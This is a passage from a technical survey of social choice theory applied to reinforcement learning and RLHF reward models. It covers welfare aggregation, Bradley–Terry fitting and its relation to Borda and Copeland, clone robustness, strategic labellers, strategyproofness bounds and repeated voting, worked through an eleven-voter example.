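u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

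A small example shows how multiplying utilities breaks these conditions. One set of rules gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, another gives them 1 and 9, and a third gives them 5 each. Choosing between the two unequal sets by coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the equal rules. A planner that multiplies utilities after the coin lands scores the toss at 9 and the equal rules at 25, so it is not indifferent. A planner that multiplies expected utilities scores both at 25, but it then values the toss above either of its outcomes, which no expected-utility maximiser would do.

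A reinforcement learner has to choose between these two calculations, because the same policy can have different results in different runs. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends the first when the result of a single run matters most, and the second when a policy runs many times and people accumulate the gains.

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. Doubling the weight on each member of B gives U 76 points, N 84 and E 62, so the planner would choose N. There is also a dispute about what the utilities mean. They come from choices between lotteries, and a person's attitude to risk may differ from how well off they are. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply that if a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk extends to lotteries in a way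 that meets Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem leads to a weighted utilitarian sum. This supports Harsanyi's reading of the numbers, but it gives someone who doubts utilitarianism little reason to add them up.

### Four axioms for the product

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, make a case for the product. They propose four axioms for any measure of how good a policy is for a group:

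- Pareto optimality: if a policy is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it scores higher.
- Independence with neutrality: the order of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's utilities under them.
- Anonymity: swapping people's names changes nothing.
- Continuity: if a policy's score lies between the scores of two others, some mixture of those two has the same score.

If every state has at least four available actions, any measure that meets all four axioms ranks policies in the same order as the product. The minimum fails the first two axioms. It fails the first because helping anyone except the worst-off person leaves it unchanged.

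The result depends mostly on the second axiom, under which raising one person from 1 to 2 counts for as much as raising another from 100 to 200. This is attractive if the two scales have nothing in common, but a designer who thinks the gains are comparable has no reason to accept the axiom.

The axiom also removes one incentive to lie, because nobody gains by multiplying all their reported utilities by ten. Voters can still gain by misreporting the ratios between their utilities. If one member of C reports a utility of 0.1 for N instead of 3, the product for N falls from about 91 million to 3 million. E then wins with 6.6 million, and that member gets a utility of 5 instead of 3. Mandal and Gan's main analysis assumes that everyone's rewards are known, so this problem does not arise there.

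They do analyse a planner that has to learn how its environment works. Its regret is the sum, over T runs, of the gap between the best possible product and the product its policy achieves. For n people, runs of H steps, S states and A actions, they prove that some environment forces a regret of at least

C × n × (H/2)ⁿ × √(SAT),

where C is a constant. With runs of 100 steps, each additional person multiplies (H/2)ⁿ by 50. For the minimum, their algorithm's regret has an upper limit that does not depend on n.

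The proof uses an environment in which the planner must find the one action that leads to a good state with a chance slightly above one half. Everyone has the same rewards, so the difficulty does not come from conflict. The best product there is about (H/2)ⁿ, so the bound grows only in proportion to n as a share of that product. If the planner used the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same way, the share lost by missing the right action would not depend on n. The exponential bound therefore comes more from the units of the product than from any special difficulty in learning what is good for a large group.

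### Voting on every possible policy

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid comparing people's utilities. They apply voting rules to all the policies a planner could follow, rather than to a short list of objectives.

Their method starts by describing a policy by what it does over time. For each state s and action a, d(s, a) is how often the policy is in that state and takes that action. Person i's expected reward is then a simple sum,

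Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a),

where Rᵢ is that person's reward function. Dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of state s recovers the probability that the policy takes action a there. The frequencies that some policy can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

In the eleven-voter example, suppose the planner can impose U, N or E each year, and people care about their average utility. The polytope of policies is then a triangle with U, N and E at its corners. The point halfway between U and N is the policy of imposing each half the time.

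Voters cannot number infinitely many policies from best to worst, so Alamdari and colleagues measure the share of the polytope's volume that is no better for a voter than a given policy. N is the second choice out of three for a member of A, but its utility of 6 is much closer to the worst choice's 4 than to the best choice's 12. Always imposing N is therefore at least as good as only 25% of policies for that voter. The shares reflect the sizes of the gaps between choices, which an ordinary ranking leaves out. They also stay the same if the planner rescales or shifts a voter's utilities.

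Several rules can use the shares:

- Under α-approval, a voter approves every policy that is at least as good as a share α of all policies, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Plurality is the case α = 1.
- Borda adds up the voters' shares and picks the policy with the highest total.
- Max-quantile makes the lowest share among the voters as high as possible.
- The proportional veto core gives a group containing x% of the voters the power to veto x% of the policies. The group can block a policy if its members all prefer more than (100 − x)% of policies to it.

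The first three rules choose the following mixtures in the example.

| Rule | Time under U, N, E | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% approval | 63%, 0%, 37% | 9.1 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Borda | 29%, 71%, 0% | 7.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Max-quantile | 31%, 34%, 35% | 7.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

At an approval threshold of 80%, A and C together provide seven approvals, and the sum of utilities breaks ties. At 90%, no policy satisfies two groups, so A's five votes decide and the planner always imposes U. The veto core rules out the Borda mixture because C can block it. C's members are 18% of the voters, so they can block a policy if they prefer more than 82% of the others to it, and they prefer about 96% of policies to the Borda mixture. No group can block the max-quantile mixture.

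Volumes depend on how the designer describes the planner's actions. Suppose the designer lists N twice, as two versions that differ only in their paperwork. The triangle becomes a four-cornered solid with more of its volume near N. Borda then imposes U about 80% of the time and E the rest, although nobody's preferences have changed. The method avoids the arbitrary scale of utilities, but its result depends on an arbitrary choice about what counts as a separate action.

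### Guarantees and computation

Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone finds at least as good as 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies. For ℓ state-action pairs, the exact guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1). In the triangle, ℓ is 3, so the guarantee is 44%, and the max-quantile mixture reaches 51%.

The proof uses the polytope's centre of gravity. For each voter, the policies as good as the central one form a flat cut through the centre, and a theorem of Branko Grünbaum shows that no such cut can leave less than the guaranteed share on either side. The central policy doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so other policies are often much better. To find one, the planner guesses a share, works out the utility each voter would need, checks whether any policy gives every voter at least that much, and raises or lowers the guess accordingly.

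To find a policy in the veto core, the planner has each of the n voters in turn cut away about 1/n of the polytope, removing the policies they like least. Some policies always remain, and the planner picks the remaining policy with the highest total utility. Both searches are fast in theory if the planner can estimate volumes.

Finding the plurality winner among policies is NP-hard, even to approximate well, although plurality is the simplest rule on a short ballot. Alamdari and colleagues show this by constructing cases in which each state is a dispute between two voters and the planner must side with one of them. A policy can be ideal for a whole group only if no two of its members are in dispute, so finding the plurality winner means finding the largest group without disputes. Approval voting is also NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, but easy for those below 1/e. It is not known whether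 finding the Borda winner is hard, but a policy that gives every voter a share of at least q always gets at least a fraction q of the best possible Borda score.

Despite the worst cases, the researchers could run all these rules on a moderately large problem. In their simulation, a planner monitors five warehouses, each of which can be normal, risky or the site of an incident, giving 243 states. The planner can inspect at most one warehouse at a time, so it has six actions. Participants care about different warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each participant's penalties by a random factor. Every rule took less than ten minutes, though estimating the volumes from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours.

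The table shows the results after rescaling each participant's utility to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the participants' utilities, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
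| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian planner did badly mainly because it treated the random factors as real differences in how much people cared, while the scoring removed those factors. If they had reflected real differences, the planner's choices would have been easier to defend. The comparison also left out relative utilitarianism, which removes differences of scale without using volumes. The experiment shows that relying on arbitrary units can lead to bad choices, but not that volumes are the best remedy.

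The method is also difficult to apply to a planner that sets taxes, because it needs a known environment that responds to each action in a fixed way, and people who are still adapting to new rules do not provide one.

Alamdari and colleagues also assume that the planner knows each person's reward function accurately, perhaps from watching their behavior. They expect that no reasonable rule of this kind is strategyproof, but think manipulation would be difficult because people would have to act out false preferences instead of just stating them. That protection is weaker where pretending is easy, as it was for the worker who cut their hours to get a lower tax rate. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) estimates each group's rewards from its members' comparisons, and likewise assumes that nobody answers strategically.

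### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can be inefficient when people's beliefs differ. In its example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get by sharing. No robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can give both of them that expectation.

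A policy is Pareto-optimal if nobody can expect more unless somebody else expects less. Critch and Russell prove that such a policy must evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs, and must multiply each person's initial weight by the probability they had assigned to what the planner has since observed. If everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

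Suppose B's members think there is an 80% chance of a good harvest, while A's and C's members think it is 40%. The harvest does not affect the payoff table, and everyone starts with the same weight. After a good harvest, each member of B has twice the weight of a member of A or C, and the planner imposes N by 84 points to 76. After a bad harvest, each member of B has a third of the weight of a member of A or C, and the planner imposes U. Members of A, B and C expect 9.6, 5 and 3.6 from this bet on the harvest, each according to their own beliefs. Tossing a fair coin between U and N would give them an expected 9, 3.5 and 3.5, so everyone prefers the bet.

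They may no longer accept it after the harvest. Once the harvest turns out to be good, all seven members of A and C would be better off under U, and they could vote to make the weights equal again. B's members could foresee this, so they would have little reason to agree to the bet. Critch and Russell note that such an agreement works only if people remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled, and they leave the case in which people keep control of the system to future work. A rule that stopped voters from changing the weights would protect the agreement, but it would also reduce their control over the planner.

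Critch and Russell also assume that everyone knows what the others believe. If the planner had to ask, people could gain by lying. Suppose B's members really agree with everyone else that the chance of a good harvest is 40%. If they say so, the weights stay equal, the planner always imposes U and each of them gets 1. If they claim it is 80%, the planner imposes N after a good harvest, and their expected utility rises to 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.

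## When the objective is learned from comparisons

When people vote on pairs of outcomes, the designer fits a reward model to their answers, and the planner maximises the model's score. AI companies train language models in a similar way through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called labellers choose the better of two responses to a prompt. When labellers disagree, fitting the reward model settles the disagreement, so it acts as a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this rule.

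### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outcomes x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the probability that a labeller prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that minimise the loss

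−Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with one term for each answer. An answer adds little to the loss if the chosen outcome already scores much higher than the rejected one, and a lot if it scores much lower.

The formula treats disagreement as noise. It assumes that all labellers have the same scores in mind and sometimes pick the worse outcome by mistake. That may be reasonable when they are judging which of two photographs is sharper, but the eleven voters disagree because different rules suit them.

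### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Suppose every voter compares every pair of outcomes once, and the model can give each outcome any score. Let p(x, y) be the share of voters who prefer x to y. If r(x) rises slightly, the loss per voter changes at the rate

Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y)],

summed over all the other outcomes y. At the minimum this rate is zero, so

Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)).

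The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of voters. Adding ½ to both sides, as if x had tied with itself, makes the right side a sum over all outcomes, including x. This sum is the same increasing function of r(x) for every x, so an outcome with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank players in tournaments. If everyone prefers one outcome to all the others, for example, the best-fitting scores are not finite. Designers therefore often add a small penalty for large scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

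In the payoff table, N has 13 Borda points and U has 12, so the fitted reward is highest for N. With U's reward set to 0, N's is 0.12 and E's is −0.50. The model's predictions match the votes poorly.

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| U or N | 64% | 47% |
| N or E | 82% | 65% |
| E or U | 55% | 38% |

The model gets two of the three majorities wrong, although the ranking U, N, E would have got only one wrong. More data would not help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) tests for this kind of conflict by converting each share into log-odds and adding them up around the cycle. Here, log(7/4), log(9/2) and log(6/5) add up to about 2.25. But for any set of scores, the gaps r(U) − r(N), r(N) − r(E) and r(E) − r(U) add up to zero.

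The scores contain very little information about strength of preference. Suppose the voters do make mistakes, and each follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities as scores. A member of A, with a gap of 6 between U and N, picks U 99.8% of the time. If that gap doubled to 12, the share of all answers in favour of U would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with two people, two outcomes and unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the average of their rewards to within any fixed error. Asking each person more questions could help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how people's preferences vary, two linked answers from each labeller reveal the mix of preferences in the population, which one answer each cannot do.

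### Reducing the answers to majority votes

Some developers collect several answers to each question, keep only the majority's choice, and treat the minority's answers as mistakes. As Halpern and colleagues explain, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels ranks outcomes by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule.

Suppose six voters rank U > N > E and five rank N > E > U. If every voter's answer to each comparison counts, N beats U by 16 points to 12, because nobody ranks N last. If only the majority's answer to each comparison counts, U comes first, because it beats both N and E by 6 votes to 5. The Copeland rule always picks the outcome that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and Borda doesn't guarantee this. However, Copeland counts a win by one vote the same as a unanimous win.

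For the eleven voters, each of U, N and E wins one contest and loses one. The fitted model gives all three the same score, so the planner can't use the scores to choose between them.

### Near-copies

Suppose we add U′, a slightly worse version of U that every voter ranks just below it. The voters' opinions of U, N and E haven't changed, but U gains a point from every voter for beating U′. The Borda scores become 23 for U, 17 for N, 14 for E and 12 for U′, so the fitted reward is now highest for U instead of N.

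The switch happens even if voters can barely tell that U′ is worse than U. If they split evenly between the two, U and U′ get 17.5 points each and N gets 17. Adding more copies can change the winner again.

| Versions of U | Each version of U | N | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 17 | 14 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 49 | 62 |

With many versions of U in the data, each outcome's score depends mostly on how it does against U, and E is the outcome that beats U by majority. So a designer could get any of the three results by choosing how many versions of U to include. A designer could also skew the result by accident. A planner that has been adjusting its tax rates in small steps will have records of many similar outcomes, and comparisons drawn from those records will heavily overrepresent the current rules.

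Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an outcome close enough to an existing one changes the existing scores as little as we like, and gives the two near-copies almost equal scores. They prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense, and propose giving less weight to outcomes that resemble others. An outcome's weight is the share of all possible outcomes that lie closer to it than to any other outcome in the data, and each comparison in the loss is weighted by the product of its two outcomes' weights. In their example, the possible outcomes fill a square, and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last corner lowers the other two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy split the rest very unequally.

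In the eleven-voter example, suppose N and E each have weight 1 and U and U′ each have weight ½. If voters split evenly between U and U′, N comes first again. But if all eleven always prefer U to U′, U still wins, with a weighted score of 20.25 to N's 18.5, counting each outcome's tie with itself. The proof of robustness assumes that preferences change smoothly from one outcome to the next, so people choosing between near-copies split almost evenly. Voters who notice tiny differences and never make mistakes do not fit this assumption.

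The designer also has to decide what counts as similar. Two lists of incomes may have almost the same average and spread even though different people are at the top. Under a measure based on those two numbers, the lists would be nearly identical, but the people on them wouldn't see them as the same.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of labeller, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-copies to the data, the topic the standard fit scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted fit's scores barely changed. They designed the test to show that the problem can occur, so it doesn't indicate how often near-copies matter in real data.

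Another approach, the maximal lottery, avoids scores. It picks an outcome at random, with probabilities set so that, against any fixed alternative, at least as many voters on average prefer the outcome drawn as prefer the alternative. For the eleven voters, it picks U with probability 7/11, N with 1/11 and E with 3/11. Adding U′ doesn't change these probabilities, because every voter prefers U to U′. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding exact copies of an outcome never affects the chances of the other outcomes, but that adding approximate copies sometimes can, however close they are.

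The lottery also has a better worst case for total utility. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people pick the outcome they prefer. For large η, the best possible total can be about η times what the standard fit achieves, or possibly more. For the lottery, the ratio is at most about η/2, and no method that sees only one comparison from each person can guarantee a lower ratio. For a planner that sets taxes, though, a lottery would leave the choice between very different rules to chance.

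### When the reward model is too simple

The Borda result assumes that every outcome can have its own score. A real reward model must also score outcomes that nobody compared, so it calculates scores from features the outcomes share. This can break Arrow's Pareto condition, which Borda meets. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that models whose score is a weighted sum of features can give the lower score to an outcome that everyone prefers.

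Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example that needs only one voter. Suppose the features are the change in average income and the change in equality. The voter gives income a weight of 0.5 and equality a weight of 1. There are three outcomes:

- a raises income by 1 and leaves equality unchanged.
- b is the status quo.
- c lowers income by 0.01 and raises equality by 0.01.

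The voter values a, b and c at 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so ranks them a, c, b. The model's weights can take any values whose squares add up to 1. To minimise the loss, the model should score a far above both b and c, because those two comparisons involve big differences. It therefore puts nearly all its weight on income and about 0.004 on equality. This makes the score of c slightly negative, so the model ranks b, the status quo, above c, although the only voter prefers c.

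Because the weights are limited, the largest differences leave little room for smaller ones. With several voters, no explicit limit is necessary, because a large gap in score is heavily penalized on any pair that people disagree about.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with a more flexible model, one whose scores are polynomials of any fixed degree. In their construction, two-thirds of the voters care only about one feature and the rest only about another. Along a series of outcomes, the first feature rises while the second falls by more. The fitted model gives higher scores to the later outcomes, which the majority prefers, so its score rises as the sum of the two features falls. Two of the outcomes are almost identical, but one is slightly better on both features. Every voter prefers that one, but the model gives it the lower score because its sum is higher.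 For a quadratic, eight outcomes are enough to force this result.

They prove a similar theorem for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on the parameters. In both theorems, for each model size there are data that a model of that size fails to fit correctly, though a larger model might succeed. The theorems do not show how common such data are.

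The designer can also change the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between its two outcomes' features. They show that a weighted-sum model respects unanimous preferences if these differences point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, provided that at least two voters care about different things. If the lengths vary, covering all directions equally doesn't guarantee this. A designer can rescale the lengths, but covering the directions evenly may require new questions. If the comparisons come from a planner's trials, they will probably cover some directions much better than others, since the planner can't change income, equality and employment independently.

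Even with ideal data, the model can go against majorities that form a consistent ranking, though it is less clear whether it should follow them. If 51% of voters care only about income and 49% only about equality, following every majority means ignoring equality completely, and a shift of 2% of the voters would reverse the result.

More detailed features have their own drawback, which is that they can expose more cycles in the preferences. Dong and colleagues consider three responses in a cycle, with two-thirds of labellers on the winning side of each comparison. A model that cannot tell two of the responses apart wrongly predicts an even split between them, but a model that can distinguish all three has to fit the full cycle, which no scores can do. The researchers split the model's error into a part that shrinks as features become more detailed and a part that tends to grow as more cycles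 become visible. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Extra detail can't worsen the best possible fit, because a model could ignore it. The rise in total error must therefore also reflect limits on the models or their training.

### Labellers who answer strategically

In the Borda count, two members of A could make U win by ranking N last. When voters compare pairs, each of the two only has to say falsely that E is better than N. These two false answers, out of 33, are enough to switch the fitted reward from N to U.

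In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who do this deliberately. Each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and a dishonest labeller answers as if their weights were different. The designer knows who gave which answers, estimates each labeller's weights separately and looks for the policy with the highest average utility.

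Exaggeration works here much as it does when people vote by averaging. Suppose outcome a has ½ of each of two features, while b has ¾ of the first and none of the second. One labeller cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. The total utility is 1 under a and ¾ under b, so the planner should pick a. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature, a appears worthless to them. The reported totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b, and the planner picks b. The first labeller's utility rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0. In a slightly different example, the same lie succeeds against a method that maximises the minimum utility.

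A single labeller who lies can destroy almost all the value of the result. In an eleven-labeller version of a case constructed by Kleine Buening and colleagues, ten labellers get a utility of about 1 from option a and nothing from option b. The eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b, but claims to care intensely about another feature of b that matters to nobody. This makes b appear worth slightly more to the eleventh labeller than a is to the other ten combined, so the planner picks b, and total utility falls from about 10 to 0.01.

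The liar can exaggerate a preference for b over a by choosing b every time, without ever stating an implausibly large number, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats more consistent choices as evidence of a larger gap between the options. Honest labellers who favour a by a gap of 1 choose it only 73% of the time.

### The price of honest answers

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. With eleven labellers, that is about 9%.

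For methods that always pick a definite outcome, the proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose each labeller's favourite outcome is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and everything else almost nothing. If at least three outcomes can win, a strategyproof method must follow one labeller. That labeller's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, and that labeller's second choice may be everyone else's favourite. The method then achieves a total value of about 1, when the second choice would have given almost k, the number of labellers. If only two outcomes can win, everyone may want something else, so the total can be close to zero.

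Methods that choose at random need a different theorem. The short proof cites Gibbard–Satterthwaite for both the deterministic and random cases, but the full proof uses Gibbard's theorem about lotteries, which leaves only mixtures of rules that depend on one voter and rules with two possible results. It cites his 1978 paper instead of the 1977 one. In the example for the random case, each labeller has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice from a long list of candidates. A rule that follows one labeller picks that labeller's favourite, and a rule with only two possible results will usually miss the shared second choice.

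The second half of the proof has a gap. It gives each ranking one fixed set of utilities, so it shows only that labellers with exactly those utilities have no reason to lie, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires this for all utilities that fit the ranking. The 1/k limit holds for methods that pick a definite outcome, but lotteries that respond to strength of preference need a further argument. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that nobody has yet fully described the strategyproof lotteries of that kind.

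The typical case may also be much better than the worst one. Picking one of the eleven voters at random and imposing their favourite rules gives an expected total of 62.9 in the payoff table, or 87% of the 72 that U provides.

### A median of learned weights

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use medians, which are strategyproof for single-peaked preferences on a line. Their method has four steps:

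1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their answers.
2. For each labeller, find the range of weights that would fit the answers reasonably well.
3. Take the median across labellers for each feature separately, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
4. Judge each policy by the lowest score that any of these medians gives it, and pick the policy with the highest such score.

The main assumption is that the planner can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If it knew the labellers' weights exactly, it would raise every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lower every feature with a negative one as far as possible. With an odd number of labellers, this is a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature. A labeller who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, and claiming to want less can only make the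 result worse for them.

Because the planner has to estimate the weights, an error may give a median the wrong sign, and this can create a small reason to lie. With high probability, labeller i's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeller answers, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. κᵢ is smaller when labeller i's questions provide better information about all the policies the planner might choose. Guarantees for honest data usually need good information only about the best policy, but a lie could push the planner towards any policy. Four times as many answers halve the bound.

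If everyone is honest, or follows a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the average utility falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how well the questions cover the best policy. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. Keeping the second term constant with ten times as many labellers takes roughly a hundred times as many answers from each. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove similar bounds for policies that act over many steps.

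The first term depends on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. This is true if the population is symmetric, but not in general. Suppose six of eleven labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and five give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.4, so the planner should raise the feature, but it lowers the feature because the median is −0.1. The result would be the same in a larger population with the same proportions.

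The assumption that features are independent is also hard to satisfy for a planner that sets taxes, because increasing equality usually means giving up some income. Such trade-offs are largely why people need to vote.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that when a system makes many separate choices between two options, voting on each choice separately is strategyproof, so labellers gain nothing by answering dishonestly. They also show that the standard pooled fit approaches such a vote as labellers stop making mistakes, if it learns from the same mix of questions that it will later face. Their result concerns a system that picks each option with the probability its reward model predicts. If 60% of labellers prefer an option, the system chooses it about 60% of the time. Two members of A can still manipulate a planner that always imposes the highest-scoring rules.

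### Small errors and strong optimisation

Training a language model on a reward usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the best policy under such a penalty, which is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)),

where π₀(y) is the original probability of outcome y, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. A planner that simply maximises its reward is the limiting case in which β grows without end.

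Suppose U, N and E start with equal probabilities. The table shows how often the planner would impose N, first with honest answers and then after two members of A falsely say that E is better than N.

| β | N, honest answers | N, two false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% |
| 20 | 92% | 8% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The two lies make a modest difference when β is 1 but almost completely reverse the result when β is 50, even though the reward model changes by the same amount in each case. The gap of 0.12 between N and U came from a single Borda point. Near-copies or an uneven choice of questions could move the scores by as much as the lies did.

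Searching through more possible rules adds to the danger, because the planner becomes more likely to settle on rules that the reward model has overrated. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 sets of rules that are all equally good, and the reward model makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring set will look about 0.32 better than it is, which is more than twice the gap between N and U.

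A designer can reduce these effects by keeping β low, but the planner then acts less on what people said. With honest answers and a β of 1, it would still impose E 22% of the time, although E has the lowest score. A low β also gives more weight to the starting probabilities, which the labellers cannot influence.

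## What changes when the vote is repeated

Suppose the eleven voters choose every round between the current objective and the one that a majority prefers to it. The majority cycle then takes the planner from U to E, then to N, and back to U every three rounds, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

The table compares this rotation with keeping one objective for good.

| Objective | A | B | C |
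|---|---|---|---|
| U in every round | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| N in every round | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| E in every round | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rotation, average per round | 7.33 | 3.67 | 4 |

The averages hold only if everyone adapts to new rules immediately. Suppose people get only half their usual utility in the first round after a change, because the planner is still searching and they are still adjusting. With a vote every round, every round follows a change, so the averages fall to 3.67, 1.83 and 2. All eleven voters would then be better off if the planner kept N, or kept E, permanently. If they voted only every fourth round, the averages would rise to 6.42, 3.21 and 3.5.

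Voters who look ahead might stop the rotation. Members of B get 4 a round if E stays and 3.67 if the rotation continues, so they could vote against N when it challenges E, and E would survive by 6 to 5. But if they expected N to last, they would vote for N because it gives them 6. Looking ahead does not remove the cycle, because each objective still loses to another if voters expect the replacement to be permanent.

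### Taking turns on purpose

If nothing is lost when the rules change, rotating among U, N and E is not wasteful, because no other division of the planner's time could help one group without hurting another. This follows because 4a + 7b + 11c = 99 for every division of time, where a, b and c are the average utilities of members of A, B and C.

Taking turns can be better for everyone than a compromise. Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer give an example in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* with two people and three options. One option gives the first person a utility of 3 and the second person 0, another does the reverse, and the third gives each person 1. A planner that maximises the product of utilities within each round always picks the third option. If it alternated between the other two, each person would average 1.5 per round.

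Freeman and colleagues therefore maximise the product of people's long-run utilities. One of their methods weights each person by 1 divided by the utility they have accumulated so far, then picks the option with the highest weighted sum. With the payoff table, this method ends up choosing N about 70% of the time and U about 30%. The groups' average utilities are 7.8, 4.5 and 3.3, and the product of everyone's long-run utilities is about 129 million, compared with 91 million if N is always chosen. But the method needs people to report their utilities truthfully, and Freeman and colleagues mostly leave strategic voting to future work.

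A designer who knows only the voters' first choices could give each objective a share of the rounds equal to its share of the votes. In eleven rounds, U would get five, N four and E two. The average utilities of 8.36, 3.36 and 3.82 equal the expected utilities from drawing one ballot at random. Each voter's best strategy is still to name their true favourite, as with a random draw, but the result no longer depends on luck. This holds only if the rounds are alike and switching objectives between them causes no loss.

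### A budget of reports

Dividing the rounds according to voters' first choices ignores how strongly they feel. In a single decision, a voter can always claim to care intensely, but *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how a designer can limit how often each voter makes this claim over many decisions.

In one example, two people repeatedly choose between two options. Each time, each person is equally likely to prefer either option, and equally likely to care weakly or strongly. Getting their way is worth 1 if they care weakly and 2 if they care strongly. Ideally, the person who cares more would win each disagreement, with a coin toss if they care equally. This fails for a single decision because both people would always claim to care strongly. The best the designer can do is hold a vote and toss a coin if they disagree, which gives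 each person an average of 1.125.

Now suppose there are 100 such decisions. For each of the two options, each person must report a strong preference exactly 25 times and a weak preference exactly 25 times. The designer treats every report as true. A strong report wins seven times in eight and a weak one five times in eight. If someone swaps their reports on a decision they care about weakly and one they care about strongly, they gain ¼ × 1 on the first and lose ¼ × 2 on the second. Honest reports are better, so the average rises towards 1.1875.

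Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that such budgets work for a wide range of target rules. The target must be efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's. As the number of linked decisions K grows, people's utilities in every equilibrium approach what they would get if everyone were honest. Each person can secure nearly that much by being as honest as the budget allows, whatever the others do, and groups gain almost nothing by colluding. With more than two people, the designer must also check for voters whose reports track another's suspiciously closely, and replace those reports with random ones.

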